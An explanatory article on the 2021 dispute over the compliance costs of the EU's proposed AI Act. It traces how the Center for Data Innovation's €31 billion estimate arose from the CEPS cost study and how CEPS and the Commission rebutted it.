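# CEPS's "Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act" and the dispute over compliance costs

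## The AI Act proposal and the Commission's cost study, 2020 to April 2021

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and by September two think tanks were arguing about its cost. The Center for Data Innovation (CDI) in Washington said the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank focused on EU policy, replied that CDI had misused a cost study that CEPS had co-written for the Commission. Both sides took their numbers from the same tables, so most of the dispute is about what those tables contain and how much guesswork went into them.

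### What the Commission proposed

The proposal graded AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few practices, including subliminal manipulation likely to harm people and general-purpose social scoring by public authorities. It tightly restricted remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public spaces. It required only disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. Most other AI faced no new duties, though firms could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

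Nearly all the cost comes from the remaining tier, high-risk systems. An AI system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, or if its use, such as recruitment, appeared on a list annexed to the Act. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the official analysis that accompanied the proposal, compared this design with four alternatives, ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI.

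The provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that develops it, would have to meet requirements on training data, documentation and records, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. It would also have to run a quality management system (QMS), a set of documented procedures for keeping its products in line with the rules. Before selling the system, it would have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. Most providers of stand-alone software could do this themselves. Outside inspectors, which EU law calls notified bodies, would check some biometric systems and AI inside products they already inspected. Firms that only used a high-risk system would have lighter duties, mainly to monitor it and keep a human in charge.

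### Pricing the five requirements

The Commission hired CEPS and two consulting firms, ICF and Wavestone, to estimate what the proposed law would cost. The law's text was still changing, so Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, worked from the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document that had already named the five requirements.

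Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, which Dutch officials developed to measure red tape and which most EU governments now use. The analyst splits each legal duty into activities such as reading the rule, checking data or holding a meeting, looks up how many minutes each activity takes at a given level of difficulty, and multiplies the minutes by a wage. The analyst then adds the cost of any extra staff and anything the firm must buy. Renda and colleagues used the German government's version, which includes standard tables of how long activities take, and a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

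For training data, for example, the work comes to 5,180.5 minutes, or about 86 hours, which costs €2,763 at €32 an hour.

| Requirement | Minutes of work | Cost of that time | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
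| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

Tasks costed by the minute account for less than two-fifths of the total. The rest consists of round allowances, such as a tenth of a data scientist's year for human oversight and €5,000 for outside security testing. Renda and colleagues concede that human oversight does not fit the standard tables well, because nobody yet knew what kind of oversight the law would require. They tested their figures on industry representatives in a workshop and a questionnaire, which is a reasonable way to catch absurd numbers but weak evidence that the estimates are right.

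To express €29,277 as a percentage, the authors needed the cost of a typical system. They chose $200,000, or €170,000, from price ranges on the websites of companies that sell AI development and marketing services. This amount is the "AI unit", and €29,277 is 17.2% of it. Units measure spending rather than the number of systems, so a system that costs €340,000 counts as two units and has twice the compliance cost. The authors say the exact value hardly matters, since the experts judged the costs against a €170,000 system and only the ratio is used in the projection. This method assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs. But reading the regulation takes as long for a cheap system as for an expensive one, so the ratio probably understates the burden on small projects.

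The 17% applies only to systems that the law covers, and does not deduct work that firms already do. The study's conclusion was carelessly worded. It put the compliance cost of the proposed regulation at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost" and mentioned the restriction to high-risk systems only in the next sentence. DataGuidance, a regulatory information service, repeated the percentage without the restriction in its news item *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

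### From one unit to the European market

For the size of the market Renda and colleagues relied on commercial forecasts. The higher one, from Grand View Research in 2020, implied world AI spending of €301 billion in 2025. They gave Europe 22% of that, its share of the AI software market, which makes €66.3 billion. Their upper estimate for 2025 then runs as follows:

1. €66.3 billion divided by €170,000 gives about 390,000 AI units.
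2. 390,000 units at €29,277 each cost €11.4 billion. This would be the bill if the rules covered all AI and no firm already did any of the work.
3. The business-as-usual (BAU) factor, a deduction for work that firms would do without the law, takes off 36% and leaves €7.26 billion.
4. If 10% of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, €726 million remains.

The lower estimate starts from a 2018 Allied Market Research forecast, which implied €31.7 billion of European spending in 2025. The same steps give €5.5 billion, then €3.5 billion and finally €347 million. Renda and colleagues thought the higher forecast more likely, because several market researchers had raised their numbers during the pandemic. They kept the lower one in case the pandemic surge in digital spending proved to be a bubble.

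These costs are for 2025 alone. The upper estimate for 2022, when the authors expected the law to take effect, is €345 million. It rises each year because European AI spending was forecast to grow sixfold between 2020 and 2025.

The projection treats recurring costs oddly. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, and it includes a fifth of a full-time salary, but they apply it only to the units that firms develop that year. A system developed in 2023 that still needs its human overseer in 2025 adds nothing to the 2025 total.

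Conformity assessment roughly doubles the upper estimate. The study put the cost of an outside examination of one AI unit at €23,000 if the product had never needed such a check, and at €16,800 if it already went through one and could share some of the paperwork and testing. It assumed that 70% of products were in the cheaper group, which gives an average of €18,660. For 39,000 high-risk units, that adds €727 million and brings the total for 2025 to €1.45 billion. This total excludes the cost of setting up a QMS, which the study estimated separately.

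This half of the total is less reliable. It is based on a notified body examining every high-risk system, whereas the proposal let most providers of stand-alone software check their own. Notified bodies had also told the researchers that they rarely or never examine software this way, because nobody can test it exhaustively and they fear liability for whatever they miss. According to the study, such examinations do not seem feasible with the expertise then available. The €727 million is best read as a placeholder for some kind of verification cost.

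### How the business-as-usual factor grew from 9% to 36%

The business-as-usual (BAU) factor reduces the 2025 upper estimate by more than €4 billion before the high-risk share is applied.

Renda and colleagues had no survey of firms' existing practices. They reasoned that sectors that handle a lot of data would have more experience with data rules, above all the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and would already have done more of the work the new rules required. They took a published index of how intensively each sector uses data, updated it to 2020, and divided each sector's score by that of the IT industry, the highest, to get a "preparedness score". They then assumed that existing practice could save a firm at most 50% of its compliance costs, and assigned IT the full 50%. Transport, with a score of 0.11, got 5.6%. The weighted average saving across 17 sectors is about 9%.

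The 9% became 36% because the authors assumed that every sector would learn over time. They raised each sector's preparedness score by 5% in 2021 and by 10% the year after. For 2023 they assumed a much bigger rise of 50%, followed by 75% and then a doubling in 2025, with the IT industry's level as the ceiling. Together, these increases multiply a score by about six. Finance goes from 0.17 in 2020 to the maximum of 1 in 2025, and farming, the least prepared sector, goes from 0.03 to 0.16. The average discount stays below 10% until 2022, then reaches 13% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, the year whose results are usually quoted.

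The study offers no data for this schedule or for the 50% ceiling, though firms do get quicker at paperwork and it would be odd if the discount never grew. The label is also misleading, because only the 9% describes work that firms would do without the law. The rest of the discount comes from firms getting faster at work the law requires, and they have to pay for the slow years first. With 9% alone, the 2025 upper estimate for high-risk systems would be about €1.04 billion instead of €726 million.

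### What the authors admitted

Renda and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their estimates. They left out legal and consultancy fees, although firms said they would need outside advice for every requirement. Lawyers' rates ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the researchers saw no way to estimate the hours. They also did not estimate the cost of delayed market entry, which they called a major opportunity cost. A firm earns nothing from a product while it waits for certification. They thought it "almost futile" to estimate one-off costs across the economy while the requirements and test procedures remained undefined. Their figures mostly describe an industry that has already adjusted, and they expected costs to be higher in the early years.

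The hourly wage of €32 drew the most direct criticism. At an October workshop, most of the experts said it was too low to reflect what AI specialists earn. The researchers kept it, arguing that the critics worked in the richer member states and that an EU average suited an EU-wide estimate. Labour at or near that rate accounts for about €23,800 of the €29,277 cost per unit, so doubling the wage would raise the cost to about €53,000, or 31% of the reference value.

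Filling any of these gaps would raise the cost estimate, whereas changing the high-risk share could raise or lower it. Renda and colleagues assumed 10% and wrote that the true proportion was unknown because it depended on a definition that legislators had yet to settle. Each percentage point adds about €73 million to the upper estimate of compliance costs for 2025. Renda and colleagues also wrote that firms would respond to the law, and some small companies had told them that they might avoid regulated systems altogether. That would lower compliance costs, but the figure would not include the loss of the abandoned products. An evidence report that the UK Government published for its own work on AI rules makes the related criticism that the study counts only compliance costs and omits effects on consumer prices and public trust.

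### What the Commission kept

The European Commission used the study's figures in its impact assessment but arrived at a much smaller cost per system. It adopted the amounts for training data, documentation and information unchanged. These add up to €10,780, which it rounded to €10,000.

The Commission set aside the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, arguing that firms have to make sure their products work in any case, so only those with substandard practices would face this cost. This argument is convincing for basic accuracy testing but less so for outside security testing, which makes up nearly half of the amount and which a firm in a hurry might well skip if no law required it. The Commission also took out the €7,764 for human oversight, because that cost falls on the user of a system. It estimated the user's cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year where oversight is needed, but left it out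 of the totals. The totals therefore measure the cost to suppliers rather than to the whole economy.

The Commission then cut the remaining €10,000 by about a third for business as usual and reached €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. This step may involve some double counting, because Renda and colleagues had calculated their discount for all five requirements together, and the Commission applied one of similar size after it had already removed robustness as normal business practice.

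| Estimate for 2025 | Support study | Commission's impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements in the total | All five | Data, documentation, information |
| Cost per unit after BAU | €18,629 (11%) | €6,000 to €7,000 ("roughly 4-5%") |
| High-risk share | 10% | 5% to 15% |
| Compliance cost, EU | €347 million to €726 million | €100 million to €500 million |
| Conformity assessment, EU | €727 million | About €100 million |

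The two missing requirements explain most of the gap in compliance costs. With only the three requirements the Commission kept, the study's upper estimate would be about €267 million, close to the middle of the Commission's range. The gap in conformity assessment costs arose because the Commission counted outside checks only where the proposal required them, which it assumed would be for 5% of all AI, and priced the review of each system's documents at €3,000 to €7,500. It also assumed that these firms already had a quality management system.

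The European Commission estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications should count as high-risk. It gave one sentence of reasoning, which was that the category rested on "exceptional circumstances" and that it could not be precise because the legislators had not yet decided the list of high-risk uses. Applying those shares to a maximum cost of about €3 billion for all AI gives €150 million to €450 million, which the Commission widened to €100 million to €500 million. It expected the real cost to be lower because developers of sensitive systems take extra care anyway, but did not estimate how much lower.

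That argument is based on the intention behind the category and gives little indication of how many systems would meet the legal definition. While drawing up its list of high-risk uses, the Commission had screened a large pool of examples, including 132 from a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, but the cost chapter does not use those examples to estimate a proportion. Neither the study's 10% nor the Commission's range is based on a count of systems, and the estimated total is directly proportional to the percentage used.

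## The Center for Data Innovation's €31 billion claim, July 2021

CDI published its €31 billion estimate on 25 July 2021. It said it had started from the Commission's impact assessment, but its €10.9 billion figure for 2025 was more than twenty times the top of the Commission's range for compliance costs.

### CDI and its backers

CDI is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a larger technology policy think tank, and has staff in Washington and Brussels. Benjamin Mueller, a senior policy analyst at CDI, wrote the report. He had a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics and had been chief of staff at a financial technology company.

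Several publications looked into who pays for this work. CNBC's *Europe’s proposed A.I. law could cost its economy $36 billion* (2021) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and NBCUniversal, CNBC's parent company, among ITIF's backers. Kahn (2021), in *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation likely to have an impact*, described CDI as "indirectly funded by several large U.S. technology companies". The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) listed ITIF board members who handled government affairs or public policy for Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and other technology firms. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, called CDI a "high-profile US lobbyist". The backers had an obvious interest in the law, but these accounts do not give the sums involved or show that any company shaped the report.

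Mueller had opposed the proposal from the day it appeared. He told reporters in April that it was "a damaging blow" to Europe's AI ambitions and would create "a thicket of new rules", as Kahn reported. By contrast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, tentatively supported the proposal in the same article and asked for more clarity.

### What Mueller claimed

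Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for the report, made four main claims about the economic effects:

- Compliance would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and €31 billion over five years.
- The deterrent effect of these costs would reduce AI investment by almost 20%.
- The Act would designate more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, as high-risk.
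- A small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) quotes the report as putting the high-risk share at 35% of sectors, or €3.4 trillion of economic activity. The sectors included education, health, IT, critical infrastructure and finance, although the press release used the term "non-financial".

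The claim about small businesses implies a profit of €1 million, or 10% of turnover. The €400,000 matches the top of the support study's range for a 100-employee firm with no quality management system: €330,050 to set one up and get a first product assessed, plus €71,400 for a year's upkeep. Mueller attributed costs of "up to €400,000" to a "typical" small or mid-sized enterprise, although a typical firm does not pay the maximum.

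He also described the Act as broader than it was. He wrote that it sorted AI into three categories (prohibited, high-risk and limited risk) and that any system that could affect people's rights or safety was high-risk. This omits the largest group, systems that faced no new duties. A possible effect on someone's rights was also not enough to make a system high-risk.

Mueller argued more broadly that Europe was already behind in AI and could not afford to make it more expensive. He noted that only about 7% of non-financial businesses in Europe used AI, while the Commission wanted 75% of businesses to use it by 2030. In passages quoted in PYMNTS's *EU’s AI Law Will Have ‘Chilling’ $36B Impact, Study Says*, he found it "hard to see how this is achievable" given the cost of the Act. He also pointed to Europe's small venture capital market and expected foreign competitors to take business from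 European firms. He told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that he did not oppose all regulation, but he thought legislators should wait for evidence that existing laws on labour rights, discrimination and market power failed to deal with AI. He preferred "algorithmic accountability", which would hold the operators of AI systems responsible for the results.

This argument does not depend on the €31 billion estimate. If few firms use a technology, any extra cost is a reasonable worry. But the AI Act did not yet exist, so the 7% figure also shows that something else was holding European firms back.

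Mueller left several costs out of his total because he considered them unquantifiable. ITIF lists them in its online introduction to the report: investors would avoid European AI start-ups, the economy would digitise more slowly, and entrepreneurs would leave for countries with less bureaucracy. Some of these effects are plausible, and the support study has similar gaps. But the €31 billion is a gross cost, because Mueller subtracted nothing for accidents or discrimination that the rules might prevent.

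### How the €31 billion arises

CDI said little about its method. In the online introduction, it said only that it had used the Commission's impact assessment "and further analyses". On page 7 of the report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller wrote that the Act would cause "an additional 17% of overhead on all AI spending" and would cost more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS complained that he gave no clear explanation, and guessed that he had multiplied the 17% by the support study's higher forecast of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025.

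The arithmetic supports that guess. The table below is a reconstruction, not CDI's own working. The middle column gives the support study's upper estimates for a law covering every AI system, with no BAU discount. The right-hand column gives Renda and colleagues' upper estimates for high-risk systems only, after the discount.

| Year | All AI, no BAU discount | 10% high-risk, with BAU discount |
|---|---|---|
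| 2021 | €2.66 billion | €0.24 billion |
| 2022 | €3.83 billion | €0.35 billion |
| 2023 | €5.51 billion | €0.48 billion |
| 2024 | €7.93 billion | €0.63 billion |
| 2025 | €11.41 billion | €0.73 billion |
| Five years | €31.3 billion | €2.4 billion |

The €31 billion figure is about thirteen times the same study's estimate under its main assumptions. Nearly all of the difference comes from coverage, the share of AI investment that counts as high-risk. Assuming 10% coverage would by itself reduce €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion, while the business-as-usual (BAU) discount alone would reduce it only to €24.2 billion.

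The total is also inconsistent with Mueller's own estimate of coverage, because it applies the high-risk rate to all AI spending, while the report classes only about a third of the economy as high-risk. If 35% of AI spending were high-risk, the cost over five years would be about €11 billion before any BAU discount. This figure is rough, because a sector's share of the economy may not match its share of AI spending.

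The support study's own conclusion had already used much the same wording as Mueller's phrase about all AI spending, but the study's tables show the two cases separately.

The choice of years also inflates the total. Renda and colleagues calculated costs for 2021 as if the rules already applied, although they expected the law to take effect in 2022. Tech Monitor thought it unlikely that the Act would pass before 2023. On that timetable, nobody would have had to comply in 2021 or 2022, and leaving out those years lowers the total to €24.9 billion even with every AI system covered.

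Mueller's figure of €10.9 billion for 2025 does not fit the reconstruction, since the study's table gives €11.4 billion. Using 17% of the study's €66.3 billion forecast instead of the exact 17.2% yields €11.3 billion, which is still too high. Exchange rates do not obviously explain the gap, because a rate low enough to produce €10.9 billion in 2025 would also bring the five-year total just under €30 billion. The gap barely affects the headline figure, since the five years still add up to €30.8 billion with Mueller's number for 2025.

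Mueller also said that his figure included the cost of a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The €400,000 does include that cost, but the €31 billion cannot if the reconstruction is right, because the 17% covers only the five requirements and already accounts for the whole sum.

Mueller's later replies suggest that this reconstruction is probably right. When the Commission objected that he had applied the percentage to all AI investment, he did not deny it. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission's 10% share was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the economy was exposed. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), a CDI follow-up published in December, repeated the estimate and again criticized the 10% share without offering another derivation.

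### The claimed fall in investment

The second headline claim, that AI investment would fall by almost 20%, depends on both the 17% increase in cost and how strongly firms' investment responds to higher costs, which economists call an elasticity. In the press release, Mueller attributed the fall to a "deterrent effect" and gave no estimate of that response.

For a 17% cost increase to cut investment by 20%, every extra 1% of cost would have to reduce investment by about 1.2%. Firms might react that strongly, but the claim needs evidence. If they instead kept their AI budgets fixed and paid for compliance out of them, spending on the AI itself would fall by about 15%. The most likely explanation is that "almost 20 percent" is the 17% rounded up, with a cost presented as a loss of investment. Tech Monitor's account is consistent with this, since it gave the lost investment as "20%, or €10.9bn",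 the same sum that Mueller had given as the annual compliance cost for 2025. That sum is only 16% of the support study's higher forecast of AI spending for that year.

The effect on total AI investment also depends on how much of the market is high-risk. If investment in high-risk systems fell by 20% and those systems made up 10% of the market, total AI investment would fall by 2%. If they made up 35%, as Mueller has it, the total would fall by 7%. Even these figures assume that the money leaves AI altogether, but a company that gives up on a recruitment tool might build a warehouse tool instead.

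The two headline claims are also inconsistent. The €31 billion is the compliance cost if firms make all the forecast AI investment. If they invested a fifth less, as in the other claim, the cost would also fall by about a fifth, to roughly €25 billion.

In December, Barczentewicz and Mueller made a better argument that CDI could have used. They quoted the support study's remark that the amount of high-risk investment would depend on how firms reacted to the law, and argued that the loss of companies and products that never came into being would "vastly outweigh" the costs the study had counted. The direction of the effect is plausible, but they did not measure its size.

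The law could also draw investment towards some kinds of AI. Andre Franca of CausaLens, a British start-up, told Kahn that it could push companies towards AI whose reasoning people can inspect. CausaLens sells such systems, so Franca had an interest in saying so, but his example shows why any claim about the net effect on investment needs evidence.

### How the press carried the figure

CNBC's 26 July story converted €31 billion to $36 billion in its headline. CNBC disclosed ITIF's corporate backers and asked the Commission for comment, but did not mention that the total covered all AI. It defined high-risk systems just before giving the total, so a reader would naturally take €31 billion to be the cost of regulating those systems alone.

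PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, also repeated the figure without its assumptions. Mitra's *European Union's Artificial Intelligence Law Could Cost Over $36 Billion*, published by a smaller outlet, distorted it further by turning the estimate for 2025 into a cost of more than $12.8 billion "every year". Over five years, that would be $64 billion, well above the $36 billion in the headline.

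Hostile coverage was no more informative about the calculation. The Next Web accused CDI of "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" on 27 July but identified no errors in it. Its case was mostly a list of ITIF board members and a defence of the Act's requirements as common sense.

On 28 July, Tech Monitor examined the assumptions, publishing the Commission's objections to the calculation together with Mueller's answers. Two months later, CEPS explained why it was responding to CDI and quoted the CNBC headline as an example of the coverage the figures had caused.

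## The objections and the CEPS rebuttal, July to September 2021

The European Commission answered CDI within days through an official quoted by Tech Monitor. Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson, two AI governance specialists, released their own cost analysis on 27 August, and CEPS published its short rebuttal on 24 September.

CEPS was defending its own work and said so. It called CDI's cost figures "grossly exaggerated" and CDI's use of the study "careless". It did not mention that the study's own conclusion was worded much like the sentence CEPS criticised in Mueller's report. However, readers can check CEPS's main points against the study's tables.

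### How much AI the law covers

CEPS and the Commission both objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties fell only on high-risk systems. Mueller replied that up to 35% of the economy was exposed, but that would at most justify applying the 17% to 35% of that investment.

CEPS also rejected the 35% figure, because the Act listed particular uses of AI rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, a system was high-risk if it assessed students or helped decide who got a place. Software that drew up timetables or helped pupils practise French would fall outside the list.

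CDI's list of sectors also includes IT and technical and scientific services. The Act had no high-risk heading for either, and Barczentewicz and Mueller left both out when they listed the high-risk areas in December. Renda and colleagues had divided the compliance cost among 17 sectors according to each sector's size and the share of its firms that used AI. By their weights for 2025, CDI's sectors account for about 40% of the cost, if "critical infrastructure" means water and electricity supply. Without IT and technical services, the share is 26%, which still includes all AI systems in banks and hospitals.

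Counting by sector can also miss high-risk uses. Recruitment software was high-risk wherever a firm used it, including in factories and shops, which are not on CDI's list. So 35% is a poor measure, and the true share could have been higher, though it was probably lower.

None of this shows that the 10% figure is right, and Mueller had a point when he called it arbitrary. CEPS defended it as consistent with the Commission's range of 5% to 15%, but neither estimate came from a count of systems, so their agreement is weak evidence.

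Mueller also expected the share to grow, because regulators could extend the list and many of the Act's definitions were vague. The proposal let the Commission add new uses, but only within the areas already listed. The argument about definitions is stronger, because the proposal's definition of AI included "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and statistical methods, which could describe a lot of ordinary software. Barczentewicz and Mueller gave the example of a school that uses a spreadsheet macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. Read literally, the proposal made the macro a high-risk AI system, because it helps determine access to education.

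Some of their other examples are less convincing. They said that a tool for finding customer files in a bank's call centre would be high-risk because it relates to financial services, but the proposal listed credit scoring, not financial services in general.

A broad definition of AI also would not justify the €31 billion estimate. The market forecasts behind it did not count spreadsheets as AI, so regulating them would add costs that neither side had estimated. The study's method would also estimate these costs poorly. For a macro that cost €500 to develop, it would put the compliance cost at 17% of that, or €86, which pays for less than three hours of work at the study's wage.

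### Work that firms already do

CEPS's second correction was the business-as-usual (BAU) factor. CEPS thought it "safe to assume" that firms already do some of the required work, such as making sure their systems are accurate.

The Commission official made a bolder version of this argument, saying that normal companies have to ensure robustness and accuracy to sell their products at all. Mueller answered that, if this were true, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The official replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

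Mueller's reply fails against the support study, because a 36% discount in 2025 still leaves firms with 64% of the cost, so the law would still change much of what they do. The reply is stronger against the Commission, which had removed the whole cost of robustness and accuracy from its total. That requirement would add no cost if every firm already tested its product properly, but then it would also have no effect. If some firms did not, the law would make their products safer and also cost them money. The Commission did not estimate how many firms skipped such tests.

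CEPS's defence of the discount is also incomplete, because existing practice accounts for only about 9 percentage points of the 36% discount for 2025. If the discount stayed at 9%, a law covering all AI would cost about €28.5 billion over five years, compared with €24.2 billion under the study's rising discount.

The official also complained that CDI had ignored the benefits of regulation, such as legal certainty and public trust, which might encourage firms to invest. Mueller said there was "no evidence" that a lack of trust was holding back European start-ups. The Commission's impact assessment did cite a 2020 analysis suggesting that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. But that analysis compared a common framework with separate national ones, not with having no new rules, so its figure cannot be compared directly with the cost of the Act.

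### What each correction is worth

Mueller said in September that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", according to ITIF. The study's tables support him. The figures below are totals for 2021 to 2025 and use the study's higher market forecast. Renda and colleagues calculated the cases of 100% and 10% coverage with the discount, and the other rows scale their yearly figures.

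| Share of AI that is high-risk | Without BAU discount | With BAU discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |

At 10% coverage, the disputed discount for business as usual changes the total by €0.7 billion. Raising coverage from 5% to 15%, the range the Commission thought possible, adds €2.4 billion. Using the study's lower market forecast reduces the discounted total at 10% coverage from €2.4 billion to €1.0 billion.

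CEPS's correction covers only the five requirements. Adding the study's estimate for conformity assessment brings the total at 10% coverage to €4.4 billion. That is still a seventh of CDI's figure, but it is nearly double the compliance cost alone, and CEPS did not mention it. The total is rough because it includes the cost of an outside examination for every high-risk system.

The study's figures can produce a much higher total without applying the rules to all AI. If 35% of AI is high-risk, firms do none of the work already, and an outside body examines every system, the cost over five years is about €18 billion. These assumptions all favour Mueller, but the total is still well short of €31 billion.

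### The cost to a small firm

CEPS had a weaker case when it disputed the €400,000 figure for a small business. It gave the "original numbers" as €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system (QMS) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. In a footnote, it suggested that CDI had "simply added" €330,000 and €71,400.

CDI may well have added the cost of setting up a QMS to the cost of running it, but so did the study. Renda and colleagues give a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no QMS. Adding the two costs is reasonable, since a firm that builds a QMS also has to run it.

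CEPS's label for the lower range is loose as well. The €193,000 to €330,000 pays for more than a QMS, as the study's breakdown for a 100-person firm shows:

| Cost | No QMS yet | QMS in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the QMS | €80,100 to €160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the QMS | €32,550 to €65,100 | €32,550 to €65,100 |
| Setting up and auditing an information security system | €62,550 | €62,550 |
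| Documenting the QMS | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documenting and reviewing the first product | €13,000 to €37,500 | €13,000 to €37,500 |
| **One-off total** | **€193,000 to €330,050** | **€117,750 to €174,800** |
| Yearly upkeep | €71,400 | €71,400 |

Most of these numbers came from one person, Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described the costs of bringing a medical device to market. Six of 11 respondents at a workshop judged his estimates the most realistic, which gives them some support. But medical devices are among the most heavily regulated products in Europe, and a company selling exam-marking software might have lower costs.

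The Commission official had a better objection than CEPS did. Mueller defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, but the €400,000 figure was for a firm of 100. Renda and colleagues estimated costs for smaller firms by assuming that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed and the other half rise with the number of staff. A firm of 50 would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year without a QMS, and €159,000 to €202,000 with one. Mueller's maximum was therefore about a quarter too high. On his own assumption about profits, compliance would cost such a firm up to 32% of its profits, not 40%.

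That is still a very large cost for a small company, and an even smaller one would not pay much less. By the same formula, a firm of ten people without a QMS would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000. These sums exclude the €29,277 per AI unit for meeting the five requirements.

Some details suggest the estimates are too high. The yearly upkeep includes €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the QMS. Renda and colleagues write that a firm with an existing QMS would have this cost anyway, yet they include it whether or not the firm has one. Leaving it out lowers the estimate for a 50-person firm with a QMS to between €97,000 and €140,000. The estimates also include outside audits, which most providers of stand-alone software would not have needed under the proposal. Without the audits and the outside review of the product, the maximum for a 50-person firm with no QMS drops from €319,000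 to about €231,000.

CEPS also pointed out that the QMS is largely a one-off expense, so later products cost less. In the study, documenting and reviewing another product costs €13,000 to €37,500. Only providers of high-risk systems needed a QMS, so Mueller was wrong to write in CDI's press release that a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. A shop that bought recruitment software and used it to hire staff would not have to build a QMS.

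### Who already has a quality management system

The amount of this cost that belongs in an estimate depends on how many providers would have to build a QMS from scratch. The Commission official called that a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned already came under product safety law and had a QMS. ITIF reported that Commission staff also said including the cost in the impact assessment would have been "misleading".

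The impact assessment supports this claim for only some providers. The Commission reasonably concluded that companies whose products already undergo outside checks have a QMS. It presumed that suppliers of remote biometric identification have one too, because no customer would risk its reputation on a badly controlled system. But the proposal required a QMS from every provider of a high-risk system, including those the Commission's reasoning doesn't cover, such as a start-up selling software to screen job applicants or mark exams.

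Renda and colleagues were less confident than the Commission. They wrote that small and medium-sized firms are less likely to have a quality management system (QMS) and that many companies in lightly regulated industries might have to pay for one. They warned that the expense could keep new firms out of the market and reduce competition. But they thought the harm "should not be overstated", since firms could share systems and the cost would not deter those that had already paid it.

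Mueller used the Commission's argument against it, saying that if established companies already had a QMS and newcomers did not, the law would favour the established companies. He suggested that the Commission should "put their money where their mouth is" and reimburse firms for the expense. The official answered that the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, published with the proposal, contained support for new players. In December Barczentewicz and Mueller added that the Commission was thinking only of existing companies, when the promise of a new technology lies in companies that do not exist yet.

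Mueller had the stronger argument, and the Commission's own comparison shows how much the omission matters. The Commission compared a compliance cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system with the €174,000 of value that an average small or medium-sized firm adds in a year, which makes the burden look light. But the study's minimum first-year cost for a 50-person firm without a QMS is €216,000, more than the average firm's value added. Most small firms are tiny, so an AI developer with 50 staff would normally add far more value than the average, but the Commission should still have compared the two figures.

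Nobody had counted the providers without a QMS, so the amount this would add to the total for Europe was unknown. A thousand firms of 100 people, each setting up a QMS from scratch, would together pay between €193 million and €330 million in one-off costs. A few thousand such firms would add noticeably to CEPS's figure of €2.4 billion.

### Haataja and Bryson's analysis

Haataja was the chief executive of Saidot, a Finnish AI governance company, and Bryson was a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. Both were sympathetic to the law, and they discussed how to make it "even better" in a longer commentary, *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2022). In their paper on costs, they looked at what individual organisations that provide or use AI would pay, and left the effect on the whole economy for later.

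Haataja and Bryson criticised the Commission as well as CDI. They noted that the Commission had interpreted some of the support study's figures differently and excluded some categories of cost. A company that budgeted from the Commission's totals alone would set aside nothing for human oversight, robustness testing or a QMS. They ended by listing topics on which they thought the Commission should say more, and argued that organisations need a sound financial analysis to turn legal requirements into practical plans.

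Their main complaint about CDI was that it had treated the impact assessment and the support study as one source. CEPS made the same complaint a month later, noting that the page numbers CDI cited do not exist in the Commission's impact assessment, the main part of which ends on page 89. The support study's chapter on costs begins on page 113.

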